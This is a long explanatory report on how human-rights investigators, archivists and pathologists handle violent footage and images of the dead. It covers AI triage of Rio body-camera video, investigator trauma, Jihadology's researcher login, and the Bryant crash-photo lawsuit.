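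That model missed an important kind of clip. In another recording, an officer struggled to pick the lock of a house. Once the door was open, he took off his camera and left it for more than an hour, presumably while he was inside. The software did not flag the clip at first because the lens was clear and the camera was still recording a picture. The researchers then trained a second model to find "stale scenes", in which the picture stays the same for a long time.

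For the investigators, an hour of motionless video was evidence because nothing happened in it, though a news editor would have cut it. A violence filter would be a poor guide to what matters in a case like this, since much of the important footage contained no violence.

The researchers documented more than 250 obstructions, which repeatedly occurred during arrests, shootouts and entries into homes, when a camera was most needed. None of the killings appeared in the footage they reviewed.

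### What people checked in the Rio investigation

Human Rights Watch describes its method for the footage as custom-built software, AI and expert review. From that description, the software could run models on the organisation's own computers or send files to a company's servers. The difference matters for sealed evidence, for the reasons OHCHR gives about third parties.

The researchers also used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to work through 2,800 pages of autopsy files, again with expert review. They interviewed 41 witnesses, relatives and officials, and analysed nearly 600 other videos and photographs.

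People had to interpret the models' output. A model can detect that a lens went dark, but it can't determine whether the officer meant to hide something. Human Rights Watch says it is unclear why the officer in the alley covered his camera, though prosecutors later charged him with tampering.

Rio's prosecutors also analysed the cameras of 51 members of Bope, an elite police unit, and found that 17% of the officers, or about nine, had removed them, according to Correio do Povo's *Operação Contenção*. The prosecutors counted officers and Human Rights Watch counted incidents, so the two figures can't confirm each other exactly, but they support the same basic finding.

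The count of obstructions is easier to establish than the finding that no killing was recorded. The public cannot check the sealed footage, but a prosecutor with access can open each of the more than 250 clips and see whether the camera was obstructed. If the models missed other obstructions, the true number is higher. But one missed clip of a killing would disprove the second finding. If reviewers watched mainly what the software flagged, the reliability of that finding depends on how often the software misses things, and it missed the officer at the locked door on the first pass. The finding is still plausible, because most officers wore no camera and others covered or removed theirs.

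Human Rights Watch goes further and concludes that the raid "appeared lethal by design". That conclusion has to rest on the autopsies, the interviews and the records of how police planned the operation, because the obstructions alone could not establish it. They suggest that officers wanted to avoid being recorded, but that fits both a plan to kill and an attempt to hide unplanned acts.

The organisation handled publication much as a careful newsroom would. Most of the footage remains sealed as evidence, so the organisation's video uses only recordings that prosecutors have released. The video blurs the dead and opens with a warning.

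### How watching violence affects the staff

OHCHR treats distress among investigators as a danger to the investigation as well as to the person, because someone who is exhausted or traumatised may become careless about security. The protocol recommends making a plan to deal with distress before the work begins, based on awareness of one's own reactions, less exposure and support from colleagues.

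The protocol gives practical advice on exposure. Investigators can turn off the sound on a first viewing, since much of the emotional force is in the audio. They can shrink the window, or cover a body on screen while they study the buildings behind it. The protocol also says they should flag graphic files and warn colleagues before sharing them, work in pairs, take breaks, and avoid watching alone or late at night. These recommendations are sensible, but the protocol presents them as common practice, not as tested treatments.

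The closest early evidence comes from newsrooms. In *Witnessing images of extreme violence* (2014), Feinstein, Audet and Waknine surveyed 116 journalists at three international news organisations who worked with photographs and video from the public. Those who saw violent images daily reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and anxiety. The length of exposure in each shift predicted only intrusive memories. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it can't prove that the images caused the symptoms. But it suggests that organisations should consider how many days a week someone opens such files, as well as for how many hours.

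Researchers have studied human-rights investigators less than they have journalists. For *Safer Viewing* (2020), Baker, Stover and colleagues ran a small survey of students in university investigation programmes. The students found it helpful to limit exposure, process what they had seen, and keep the work apart from their private lives. The survey is a useful record of what people do, but it can't show how common trauma is among professional investigators or whether those habits prevent it.

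Studies of other groups are only partly comparable. The 2021 study *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Symptoms among Journalists Repeatedly Covering COVID-19 News* found probable PTSD in 30% of the journalists it studied, and compares this with 28.6% in an earlier study of war correspondents by Feinstein and colleagues. Both groups were exposed to suffering in many ways, so neither figure is a rate for people who watch footage at a desk. Symptom questionnaires also cannot diagnose PTSD.

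Members of the public show a similar pattern. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) reviews research on people who followed coverage of the September 11 attacks and the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. Following several hours of Boston coverage a day was more strongly associated with distress than being at the bombings. These are correlations, and some people may have watched more because they were already distressed. Investigators have training and a purpose for watching, which might protect them, but they see worse material and cannot simply switch it off.

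*Trauma behind the algorithm*, a 2026 study of people who label violent content for technology companies, argues that these workers differ from detectives, lawyers and journalists in how long they view such material, how fast they view it and how much of it accumulates. Some of the workers said their employers expected up to nine hours a day, including breaks, and monitored their screen time. An investigator who can stop, discuss a clip and see how it helps a case probably has an easier job than someone who must classify the next one within seconds. But if investigators have to clear a queue of flagged clips, their work could come to resemble labelling.

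Some conflict journalists manage the risk of traumatic footage by thinking of it as radiation, with harm depending on the dose. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a 2025 paper on the mental health of people who test AI systems for harmful behaviour, describes how these journalists write personal rules for exposure. They note how stress tends to change their behaviour, emotions, beliefs about their work and physical state, and cut back when they notice those signs. A photojournalist might, for example, start missing deadlines and drinking more.

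### Blurring, greyscale and warnings

Researchers have tested some of these protections on content moderators, whose task is narrower than an investigator's. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) tried greyscale and blurring with moderators during real reviews. Greyscale improved how the moderators felt, but a full blur made the job difficult.

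A blur that the viewer can lift seems more promising. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease gave online workers blurred images and let them reveal what they needed to see. Some of these designs reduced the emotional impact without making the workers slower or less accurate. The workers had to decide whether an image broke a rule, which a person can often do from a rough view, but a pathologist can't assess a wound that way.

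Colour can also be evidence, because it may distinguish blood from mud, one army's armband from another's, or a fresh bruise from an old one. Greyscale therefore suits the first viewing, and the investigator can restore colour for the frames that need it. Neither moderation experiment followed people long enough to show whether the changes prevent trauma, which may build up over months.

The results for warnings are weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings did not make distressing material less upsetting, made people more anxious beforehand, and did not reliably lead them to avoid the material. An investigation team still has a good reason to label its files, because a manager can use the label to assign a clip to someone who is ready for it, or to nobody.

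### Does AI triage reduce harm?

AI triage means using a model to sort footage so that people watch only part of it. The best measurement of how much viewing it saves comes from police oversight. Researchers at the University of Michigan analysed the language in New York police body-camera recordings to find stops that officers had failed to document. With the model's help, reviewers could find more than half of the undocumented stops that manual audits had found by watching 25% of the footage, about twice as many as they would find by watching a random quarter.

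It would also miss up to half of the stops. That may be acceptable when an auditor wants examples of a pattern, but it would be a serious failure if a missed clip showed that a prisoner was alive when soldiers took him away.

Models that interpret the picture also make frequent mistakes. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in about one case in four, they could not identify basic details such as whether an officer had drawn a gun or handcuffed someone. Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes this to training on staged, well-lit video, whereas real body-camera footage is grainy, blurred and fast. Phone video from an air strike would probably cause similar errors. Human Rights Watch's models had an easier task, because a covered lens or a frozen scene is simpler to recognise than an act of violence.

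Some toolmakers themselves distinguish sorting material from providing proof. UMass Amherst's *RescueBox Preview Release Available* announces free machine-learning tools, including face matching, for child-exploitation investigators. RescueBox's makers publish accuracy reports and tell users that it is not a forensic tool.

This evidence covers how much footage people watch and what they find. It shows that triage can reduce exposure, but not that it leaves investigators healthier. If a model removes thousands of hours of empty streets and parked cars, staff spend fewer hours watching, but the remaining clips may be the worst ones, one after another. Feinstein's survey gives some reason for concern, because daily exposure predicted symptoms better than time per shift did. Triage might help very little if someone still has to watch a dozen killings every morning.

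Another approach uses AI to hide disturbing parts of the evidence until the investigator chooses to look. Forensic Focus' *Andrew O'Malley, Developer of Veilio* (2026) is an interview about a product meant to protect investigators from traumatic content. A developer's account can explain a design, but it is not evidence that users suffer less trauma. The interviewer asked what happens when the AI fails to recognise something disturbing, which matters because an investigator who has come to trust the filter may be less prepared for an image it misses.

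Researchers could test this by assigning some investigators to work with triage and others to work without it, then comparing their symptoms over several months. They would also need to count missed evidence and consider the victims' interests. Bouchebel (2026), in *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI*, reports that AI in transitional justice, the effort to deal with mass abuses after a war or dictatorship, still seems to raise questions more than it provides effective results and support for victims.

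### What would happen to the market video?

An investigator who received the market video would ask the sender for the original file, since a messaging app may have compressed it and removed the metadata. She would record who sent it and when, compute a hash, and store the file securely. Everyone else would use working copies. If the video was also on social media, she would capture the page immediately in case the platform removed it.

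The video lasts 40 seconds, so investigators don't need AI to decide which part to watch. One investigator could watch it first, muted and in a small window, and note when bodies appear. A colleague matching the skyline with photographs of the town could work from frames with the bodies covered, but the pathologist would need the same frames uncovered and in colour.

A multimodal model could transcribe and translate the speech in the footage and list possible munition fragments with timestamps. The investigator would log the model's version and her prompts. A fluent speaker would check the translation against the audio, because one wrong word in the name of the military unit could implicate the wrong commander.

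Before uploading anything, she would have to decide whether the company running the model should receive the man's voice. She might transcribe that passage by hand, or run an open-weight model on an office computer. She could also send the company only still frames of the wreckage, which have no audio, and choose ones that show no faces.

A copy for the public or for a partner would have the helpers' faces blurred and the man's voice altered or removed. The original would stay unaltered. If the case came to trial, prosecutors might want the court to hear him name the unit in his real voice, so the investigator would need to ask him, while she could still reach him, whether he would accept the risk of being recognized.

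## How do archives decide who may see violent material?

Investigators keep the original of a violent video for a case, while archivists keep it for people they have never met, some of whom will have questions that nobody has thought of yet. An archivist may still be deciding who can view the video decades after losing contact with the person who filmed it.

An archive can preserve a video for decades without letting the public watch it. NYU Libraries, for example, commits in its *digital preservation policy* to making material available to the widest possible range of users, but accepts that "it is not always possible or ethical to open materials".

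### Between open access and destruction

Archivists can limit access in several ways without destroying anything, though all of them have gaps.

| Control | How it works | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Description without images | The public can read a catalogue entry but not open the footage | A detailed entry may identify a victim or witness |
| Reading-room viewing | Visitors watch on the archive's own equipment, with staff nearby | It excludes people who cannot travel |
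| Registration | Users give their name and contact details before viewing | Some will give false ones |
| Stated purpose | Applicants explain why they need the material | Staff may be unable to check the explanation |
| Time-limited closure | The archive keeps the file closed until a set date | The danger may outlast the date |
| Viewing without download | The video plays on screen, but the archive supplies no copy | A viewer can record the screen |
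| Takedown request | A person shown, or a relative, asks the archive to withdraw the footage | Copies elsewhere stay up |

The gaps matter less when an archive combines controls. A researcher might read descriptions of two hundred videos at home, register to stream ten of them, and travel to see the one that staff won't put online.

Organisations that document the war in Syria keep far more than they publish. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre stores a million documents in a private database, where its staff analyse them alongside 1.8 million other pieces of evidence. It has used the documents to support criminal trials in Europe and North America and to help families search for missing relatives. It has opened a public archive too, because it believes the documents belong to the Syrian people. Documents are easier to make public than footage, because an archivist can black out a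 name on a page, while a person's face and voice may run through a whole video.

According to *Transitional Justice in the Absence of Transition*, citizen journalists and technologists founded the Syrian Archive, which holds footage, in Turkey in 2014 and began working with reporters, lawyers and investigators at the International Criminal Court. Mnemonic, which now runs it alongside archives of other conflicts, publishes only a small part of what it holds. People can request other specific items, and staff consider those requests carefully.

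When someone asks for a single video instead of registering for a whole collection, staff can weigh the dangers of that video against that person's purpose. They might send a prosecutor the full file but a film-maker only a blurred version. Reviewing each request takes time, and people have to know that a video exists before they can ask for it, so the archive still needs good public descriptions.

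The Rockefeller Archive Center's takedown policy covers a general collection, but its procedure could also work for violent footage. If someone emails to say that an item affects their privacy or other rights, staff remove it from public view while they investigate. They are unlikely to redact the item or correct errors in it, because the center wants to preserve an authentic record.

Hiding an item before deciding on a request makes sense when the item shows a living witness, because somebody could find and kill the witness while a committee deliberates, while a historian would be delayed by only a few weeks. The procedure works less well for relatives of the dead, because in many countries privacy rights end at death and the family may have no right of its own to invoke. It can also be abused, since a soldier filmed firing into a crowd also appears in the footage and could ask the archive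 to hide the evidence against him.

### Why Jihadology added a login

Jihadology is a website that collects videos, magazines and statements by jihadist groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda. It is the closest precedent for a verified-use tier, which gives wider permissions only to users or organisations whose identity, role or purpose has been checked.

Aaron Zelin, now a fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, started Jihadology in May 2010 after struggling to find such sources for his master's thesis. He describes this in the older posts below the site's *Please Fill Out The “Researcher Online Account and Content Takedowns” Survey*. Anyone could open the material for almost nine years.

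Open access helped at least one investigation. Seamus Hughes, then at George Washington University, had heard from a law-enforcement source about an American who appeared in a video beheading soldiers. Other sites had quickly removed the video, but Hughes says in The World's *British Parliament wants to shut down extremist content online* (2018) that he found it on Jihadology and identified the man as Zulfi Hoxha.

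Winter (2019), in *Researching Jihadist Propaganda*, describes a wider benefit of shared archives, which is that they let other people check what researchers report. Jihadist groups had moved from Twitter to private channels on the messaging app Telegram, where few researchers could follow them. Those few could shape what everyone else believed about the groups by choosing what to report.

Extremists also used the archive. On one October day, pro-Islamic State channels on Telegram shared 70 Jihadology video links 1,125 times in total, according to Online Jihad's *How Jihadist Groups exploit Western researchers to promote their theology*. Another page gave supporters more than 100 issues of an Islamic State newspaper from Jihadology's file storage. Users recommended the site to each other because nobody deleted its content. The video links opened only a video player, so people could watch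 the films in a jihadist channel without seeing the research site.

These figures show that the misuse was real, but not how many people watched, what share of all jihadist links came from Jihadology, or whether the videos persuaded anyone. Online Jihad also argues that competent researchers didn't need the site, since Islamic State had released an archive of more than 5,200 video files. But if researchers could find that archive, so could supporters, and closing Jihadology would have done little more than make the videos less convenient for them to get.

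British officials thought the convenience mattered. Zelin said in 2018 that the UK government had asked him several times in two years to shut the site down. A parliamentary committee had just reported that almost all attack planners between 2012 and 2017 had downloaded, shared or consumed extremist media. That finding is weak evidence that the media caused the attacks. Hughes pointed out that he watched hours of Islamic State propaganda a week without becoming a supporter, and said that radicalisation involves talking to recruiters.

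Other archivists had always kept such material closed. The Middle East Media Research Institute, which also tracks extremist content, requires researchers to request access and sometimes pay for it. Its deputy director, Elliot Zweig, told The World that a researcher's first ethical responsibility is not to cause further harm.

The archive Jihadology put its most sensitive material behind registration in April 2019. By then it held more than 13,000 articles and about 750 gigabytes of video, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Launching an updated version of Jihadology to limit terrorist exploitation* (2019). Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative launched by a United Nations counter-terrorism body, had spent a year working on the new system. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, sponsored the work. The aim was to keep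 the worst content from terrorists and people vulnerable to recruitment, according to GIFCT's *Launching an updated version of Jihadology* (2019).

In his own announcement, Zelin instead emphasized that many universities now taught students how to find jihadist sources, so a site open to everyone was less valuable than it had been in 2010.

### How the registration system works

Zelin chooses which entries to protect, mainly those that contain or incite violence. The site's original analysis stays open to everyone. A visitor without an account sees only the title and date of a protected entry, and clicking it leads to the registration page.

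Jihadology automatically gives an account to applicants with an approved email domain. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists examples including .edu, .gov, .mil, the academic and government domains of other countries, and un.org. Other applicants must explain why they want access, and Zelin can approve them by hand. Users must log in to watch videos, and they see a warning before sensitive content. The site also limits which images and original source links unregistered visitors can see.

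The last two features address the misuse that Online Jihad found. A protected video's link, when shared in a Telegram channel, no longer opens a player for everyone who clicks it. Hiding the source links stops outsiders from using Jihadology as a directory to copies on other sites. A registered user could still record the screen and post the recording, but that takes more effort than pasting a link.

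### What an email address proves

Checking an email domain means that applicants don't have to send a passport and Zelin doesn't have to read thousands of applications. But an institutional address doesn't show why someone wants access, so a first-year chemistry student can pass the same check as a professor of terrorism studies at the same university.

The system also applies the most scrutiny to the wrong people. According to Jihadology's *Register*, applicants outside the approved domains must state a reason, while the chemistry student, whose domain is approved, gets in automatically. The same page describes everyone who can register as having a "clearly demonstrated legitimate research interest", which overstates what the check can establish.

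One FAQ answer gives .org as an example of an approved domain, although other descriptions of the system leave it out. Anyone can register a .org domain, so accepting all of them would not even prove affiliation.

The domain list also excludes people who should have access. Some researchers saw a message that the site did not accept registrations from their domain, and Zelin explained that this might only mean he hadn't added it yet. According to the FAQ, a complete list would be "next to impossible".

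Researchers without an institution depend on Zelin, Jihadology's sole administrator, to approve their access. He knows the field, so he can judge an application better than a general moderator could. But the site's only stated commitment is to examine applications as quickly as possible, and it describes no independent appeal. Zelin was still posting new material in June 2026, as entries in the site's *Yemen* category show, but it isn't clear who would approve these applications if he stopped.

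Zelin (2023), in *Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale*, warns that lists of approved researchers unfairly favour people with institutional posts and people in the West. Meili Criezis, a doctoral researcher who answered a survey for that article, made the same criticism but could not think of another solution.

Telegram used a somewhat stronger check after it removed many researchers' accounts along with Islamic State's in November 2019. To get an account back, a researcher had to email from an institutional address and supply a phone number, a short biography and a link to online proof of their identity. Zelin got his account back in six hours. A biography and a link connect the applicant to published work, which is better evidence of purpose than an email domain. They also reveal more about the applicant, and Criezis felt that giving Telegram even a username and a fake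 number was risky.

Jihadology's registrations carry a similar risk because they form a list of people who want to watch jihadist videos. In 2019, Tech Against Terrorism promised that the site would not share registration data with Tech Against Terrorism itself, GIFCT or any government. That protects researchers whose governments treat the subject as suspicious, but a hacker or a court order could still expose the list. The promise also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the system admits the right people.

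### Zelin's objection, and the missing figures

*The Case of Jihadology and the Securitization of Academia* (Zelin, 2021) examines the site's dealings with governments and technology companies and the growing calls for censorship. Zelin came to see the pressure on his site as part of a wider securitisation of academia, in which research is treated as a security problem that officials or companies must control.

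In his factual reply to the critics, he cites three studies of Telegram and Twitter, in Arabic and English, and concludes from them that the concern about Jihadology was "more conjecture than based on empirical data". This is hard to reconcile with Online Jihad's screenshots if he means extremists didn't use the site. It is easier to defend if he means the site made little difference to them, since a thousand shares in a day could still be a small part of what circulated.

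He also worries that restrictions will make researchers less inventive, and asks whether anyone could start a site like Jihadology today. That question can't be answered by counting links. He doesn't oppose every check, and thinks a list of approved researchers on the big platforms would be better than automated removals that treat scholars and extremists alike.

Figures on the login would help to settle the argument, but Jihadology's pages, the sponsors' announcements and Zelin's 2023 article do not give the number of registrations, refusals or cases of misuse. People outside the site therefore cannot tell how many impostors it has turned away or how many freelancers gave up on getting access.

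Zelin's December 2022 survey gives a small hint of who might try to gain access. He promoted it on Jihadology and Twitter, and seven of the 51 replies came from extremists who wanted to spoil the results. One gave Hitler's birthday as the date a platform first removed their account. Questions about names, employers and institutional addresses helped him filter them out. An impostor seeking access would presumably take more care to seem genuine.

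Traffic to a similar blog suggests that passwords keep out many ordinary readers. The blog, run by Belgian analyst Pieter Van Ostaeyen, had 546,000 visitors in 2015 and 1,232 in a later year, after he added a password, according to Middle East Forum's *Now Academics Studying ISIS Are Feeling the Heat of An Internet Crackdown*, a repost of a BuzzFeed News report. The password probably wasn't the only cause, because he also came to post very little. Jihadist accounts on Telegram kept mentioning the blog after he protected it.

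### The market video in an archive

An archivist who took in the market video would store the unaltered original with the investigator's hash and handling log. She would then write a public description giving the town, date, length and source, and warning that the video shows bodies and recognisable people.

The description should leave out the man who names the military unit. A researcher would find that detail useful, but the unit would also learn from it that a witness exists and which file contains his voice. The archivist could put the detail in a note that only staff can read.

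Jihadology's list of approved domains includes government addresses because the list is meant to keep out jihadists, not officials. Copying it for the market archive would be dangerous, because someone working for the government that ordered the strike could register with a work address and listen to the witness.

Registered users should therefore get only a streamed copy with blurred faces and altered speech. Mnemonic's approach, in which staff consider who is asking and why, fits the full version better. Staff might give a prosecutor a copy but ask a historian to watch it in a reading room. They could also close the original soundtrack for thirty years and check whether the man is still at risk before opening it.

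If a man asked an archive to take down a video of a strike at a market, staff could hide every public copy that day and keep the original sealed. If the sister of a woman who died in the market asked for the same thing, staff could crop the woman out of the public copy and leave the rest of the scene for people studying the strike.

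## How do pathologists control images of the dead and injured?

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease from tissue or examine bodies to find out why people died. Unlike archivists, who may never learn the names of the people in a video, pathologists usually know whose body is in a photograph, so they have duties to the patient, to the relatives and often to a court.

Those duties depend partly on the kind of picture. Almost nobody could identify a person from a photograph of their cells taken through a microscope. A surgical or wound photograph can include a tattoo, an old scar or a face. A forensic autopsy photograph, which records the examination of a violent or unexplained death, may show the whole body. It can be evidence in a trial, and the family may recognise everything in it.

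### Consent depends on the use

British doctors follow *Making and using visual and audio recordings of patients*, guidance from their regulator, the General Medical Council. Doctors who seriously or persistently ignore the council's guidance can lose their registration if they endanger patients or public trust. The rules on recordings separate the reason for taking a picture from any later use.

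| Picture | To treat the patient or find the cause of death | To teach | To publish widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope slide | No separate consent | Anonymise or code it | Anonymise it |
| Wound on a living patient | Get the patient's consent | Anonymise or code it, or get consent | Get consent if anyone could identify the patient; asking is good practice even if not |
| Body or organ at a post-mortem examination | No separate consent, but explain to relatives why pictures may be necessary | Anonymise it, or ask when seeking consent for the examination | Consider whether to consult the family |

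Whether a doctor needs separate consent for a picture does not depend on how much blood it shows. A surgeon needs no separate consent to take a keyhole-camera picture of a patient's liver, but does need it to photograph a small cut on the arm. If an unconscious patient needs immediate treatment, doctors may take pictures that are an integral part of that treatment.

The table's middle column covers pictures that doctors already took for treatment or diagnosis. When they photograph a living patient only for teaching, they must get consent first, preferably in writing. They have to explain how they will use and store the picture, how long they will keep it, and that the patient can refuse. They keep the record of consent with the picture.

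Pictures taken for treatment become part of the medical record and need the same security as written notes. A hospital can enforce need-to-know access by giving each user a login and keeping an audit log of who opened each file and when, but a picture on a doctor's own phone has no such log.

A judge can order a doctor to disclose a recording even if the patient refuses. In a coroner's case, the General Medical Council tells doctors to check with the coroner before photographing tissue for any purpose the coroner has not authorised. In the United States, a working group on death investigation (SWGMDI, 2012) advises denying the media access to records if release would interfere with an investigation, prejudice a trial or invade someone's privacy without good reason.

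### Removing the face is not enough

*Social Media Guidelines for Anatomists* describes a man in France who came across a picture of an amputated leg in a health warning on a cigarette packet. He and his family recognised the leg as his from its scars and felt "betrayed". The picture could have passed any check that looked only for faces and names.

Metadata can also identify a patient, because even a tightly cropped photograph of a wound can contain the hospital's GPS coordinates. *De-identification, Privacy, and Consent in Medical Photography*, from the training provider LabCE, recommends turning off location tagging and removing this data. It also advises against posting any medical photographs on social media.

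Professionals disagree slightly about how well a picture must hide the patient's identity. Under the American Medical Association's code, doctors should ensure that neither patients nor their acquaintances can recognize who is pictured, according to *Data After Death*, a review of the ethics of burn patients' images. *Social Media in Pathology*, a defence of online teaching by pathologists, says patients should be unable to "definitively recognize" their own case.

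The stricter test is better for violent deaths. Suppose a pathologist posts a photograph of a stab wound with the victim's age and the month of death. If only one woman of that age was killed in the region that month, her mother could be distressed by the picture without being certain that it shows her daughter. Removing identifying details can also remove the picture's teaching value, because the scar that identifies a patient may be the reason the case is interesting.

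### Sharing cases online

Pathologists have shared photographs of specimens for more than a century. Gardner and Allen (2019), in *Keep Calm and Tweet On*, add that the pathologist who takes such a photograph generally owns the copyright, though that doesn't settle whether posting it is ethical. Pathologists now discuss cases on Twitter and Facebook. The American Association of Neuropathologists' *Social Media and Neuropathology* recommends PathCast, which offers live, interactive lectures.

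Crane and Gardner (2016), in *Pathology Image-Sharing on Social Media*, argue that the immediacy and openness of social media discussions make them useful for education but increase the risk to privacy. Most of the dispute concerns autopsies, skin conditions and "gross" photographs, which show organs or tissue as they look to the naked eye. *Social Media Guidelines for Anatomists* reports that Crane and Gardner think requiring consent for every post would severely restrict pathology teaching. Pathologists often never meet the patients whose tissue they examine.

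That argument is good for slides but weaker for a hospital post-mortem that needs the family's consent, because whoever asks for that consent could ask about pictures in the same conversation.

Consent for one audience may not cover another. *ConsentObtained* quotes a patient who opened a case report at medical school and saw their face as a child. Their parents had agreed to "educational purposes" but did not know about the publication. The patient was shocked but trusted that only medical professionals would read the journal, and was much less sure about social media. The American College of Surgeons recommends that doctors get explicit consent before posting any identifiable image.

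A service that admitted only verified clinicians would come closer to what that patient had in mind. Checking medical licences would keep out people looking for gore, and members would risk professional discipline if they misused a picture. But a licence, like Jihadology's approved email addresses, wouldn't show why someone wanted to see a particular picture. A member who worked at the same hospital might also recognise the patient more easily than a stranger would, so pathologists would still have to anonymise what they posted.

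A gore classifier on a public platform might flag a photo of a diseased lung on a steel tray, which identifies nobody, and allow a clear portrait of a child with a rare syndrome.

### What relatives can stop

The leading U.S. case on relatives' interests is the Supreme Court's *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* (2004). Police found Vincent Foster, deputy counsel to President Clinton, dead in a park outside Washington in 1993. Five government investigations concluded that he had killed himself. Allan Favish, a lawyer who doubted that conclusion, requested photographs of the body under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. An appeals court ordered the government to release four of the photographs.

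The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order. It held that Foster's relatives had their own privacy interest, separate from any concern for his reputation. His sister had sworn that she had nightmares every time she saw a photograph that had already leaked to the press. The court then asked whether the public's interest in the pictures outweighed the family's.

People who request federal records normally don't have to give a reason. But because releasing these pictures would invade the family's privacy, Favish had to show that their release would probably serve a significant public interest. He alleged official misconduct, so he also needed evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe it might have happened. The court decided that he had no such evidence.

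Someone with a justified suspicion may be unable to meet this test, because the withheld photographs may be the best evidence of misconduct. The court did require less than the "clear evidence" it usually demands to overcome the presumption that officials acted properly.

Part of the difficulty was that the court could not let Favish alone see the pictures. The Act has no equivalent of an archive's reading room, where selected people can view restricted material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rules for "Survivor Privacy" in Favish* (2004) summarizes the principle as "release to one is release to all". An agency that gave autopsy photographs to a historian would also have to give them to the killer.

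Florida's law on autopsy photographs can treat people differently. The dispute behind it began after the racing driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash in 2001. His widow went to court to stop the medical examiner from releasing the photographs, and a newspaper, the Sentinel, opposed her. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Autopsies and Treatment of the Dead*, they eventually agreed that reporters could check the official account by questioning a court-appointed expert about the findings, but would not see the photographs.

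Florida closed its medical examiners' autopsy photographs, video and audio to the public that year. According to the Florida Senate's *Open Government Sunset Review of s. 406.135, F.S., Autopsy Records* (2005), the surviving spouse kept access, or the parents if there was no spouse, or an adult child if there were no parents either. The current statute, *Autopsies; confidentiality of photographs and video and audio recordings* (Florida Statutes, 2025), also lets government agencies see the material for official duties if they ask in writing.

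Journalists and medical lecturers need a court order to view the pictures unless the family appoints them as its agents. The judge considers whether the public needs the pictures to assess the government's performance, how seriously their release would intrude on the family, and whether other records contain similar information. The family receives notice and can argue against the request. If the judge grants access, the custodian or a deputy must directly supervise the viewing. A custodian who knowingly breaks the law commits a felony.

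Other states control autopsy photographs differently. The North Carolina General Assembly's *G.S. 130A-389.1* lets anyone inspect most of them under supervision, but the custodian generally may not give the public copies. In Arizona, the photographs are public records, but a judge must review them privately before release, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Autopsy and coroners reports*. North Carolina's rule makes it easier for a reporter to check a suspicious death than Florida's does, but it gives less protection to a widow who doesn't want strangers to see the photographs at all.

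### The Bryant crash photographs

Access rules like Florida's are aimed mainly at outsiders, but in the best-known recent case of misuse, the photographs came from emergency workers who were allowed at the scene.

On 26 January 2020 a helicopter hit a hillside in Calabasas, near Los Angeles, killing the basketball player Kobe Bryant, his 13-year-old daughter Gianna and seven other people. Sheriff's deputies and firefighters photographed the remains. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury orders L.A. County to pay $31 million* (2022) reports that Deputy Doug Johnson, who took close-ups, testified that he took 25 photographs. Two other officials testified that he had told them he took at least 100.

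*Plaintiff’s Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2021), a court filing by lawyers for Bryant's widow, Vanessa, traces how the pictures spread. Johnson sent them from his personal phone to a deputy at the command post, who passed them to four colleagues. Within a day, at least eleven members of the sheriff's department had taken or received photographs. The filing is one side's account, but the jury also heard about some of the later sharing. One deputy showed the pictures to a bartender, and another sent them to a friend while the two played a video game. Firefighters and their spouses saw photographs at an awards gala.

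The county replied that emergency workers had needed photographs to judge the size of the site and decide what resources to send. It also argued that quick action by senior officials, including an order from the sheriff to delete the pictures, had kept them off the internet.

Deleting copies of the images also removed evidence of where other copies had gone. The plaintiff's lawyers wrote that nobody checked the deputies' phones when the deputies reported to their station. By the time the county hired a firm to examine phones, most of the deputies involved had new ones. The sheriff testified, "I believe they were all deleted", but was less certain when a lawyer pressed him.

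Vanessa Bryant's lawyers relied partly on a 2012 appeals court ruling, *Marsh v. County of San Diego*. A prosecutor had kept a photograph of a dead child and sent it to the press, which never published it. Drawing on *Favish*, the court recognised that relatives have a constitutional right to control such images. In January 2022 the federal court in Los Angeles refused to decide the Bryant case for the county without a trial (*Order Denying Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2022).

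On 24 August 2022 a jury of nine unanimously found the county liable to Vanessa Bryant and to Chris Chester, whose wife and daughter had also died. The jurors decided that neither the sheriff's department nor the fire department had adequate policies or training on photographs of the dead. They also found a long-standing practice of sharing such pictures among sheriff's deputies, but not in the fire department.

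The jury announced awards of $16 million for Bryant and $15 million for Chester. A juror then reported that the jury had meant to award equal amounts, and Bryant agreed to a $1 million reduction, according to Law&Crime's *After Reducing Jury Award By $1M* (2022). Each $15 million award consisted of $9 million against the sheriff's department and $6 million against the fire department.

Each award was $2.5 million for past suffering and $12.5 million for future suffering. Both plaintiffs had testified that they lived in fear of the pictures appearing online. The county's central defence was that nobody had published the pictures, but this did little to address the fear that someone still might.

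In February 2023 Bryant's family agreed to a $28.5 million settlement, which included the jury's award and covered possible claims by the surviving daughters (Dalton, 2023, *Kobe Bryant’s family reaches $28.5M settlement with L.A. County*). WRAL's *Bryant's Widow Settles Suit Over Crash Photos for $28.85 Million* reports that the county's governing board approved $28.85 million. Chester had already settled for nearly $20 million, according to Law&Crime, and the county paid two other families $2.5 million. Altogether, the photographs cost the county about $51 million, not counting its own lawyers.

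### Which controls would have helped?

The simplest control would have been a rule about who could take photographs. According to the plaintiff's filing, the sheriff said only federal crash investigators and the coroner's office had any reason to photograph the scene. If the fire service needed a picture to plan its work, a wide shot of the hillside would have been enough.

A ban on personal phones would probably have helped most. A department camera that uploaded straight to a restricted case file would have left Johnson with no photographs to text to a friend. An audit log would have recorded who opened each picture, and the system could have required a reason for opening it. Several people who received the photographs admitted they had no work-related reason to have them.

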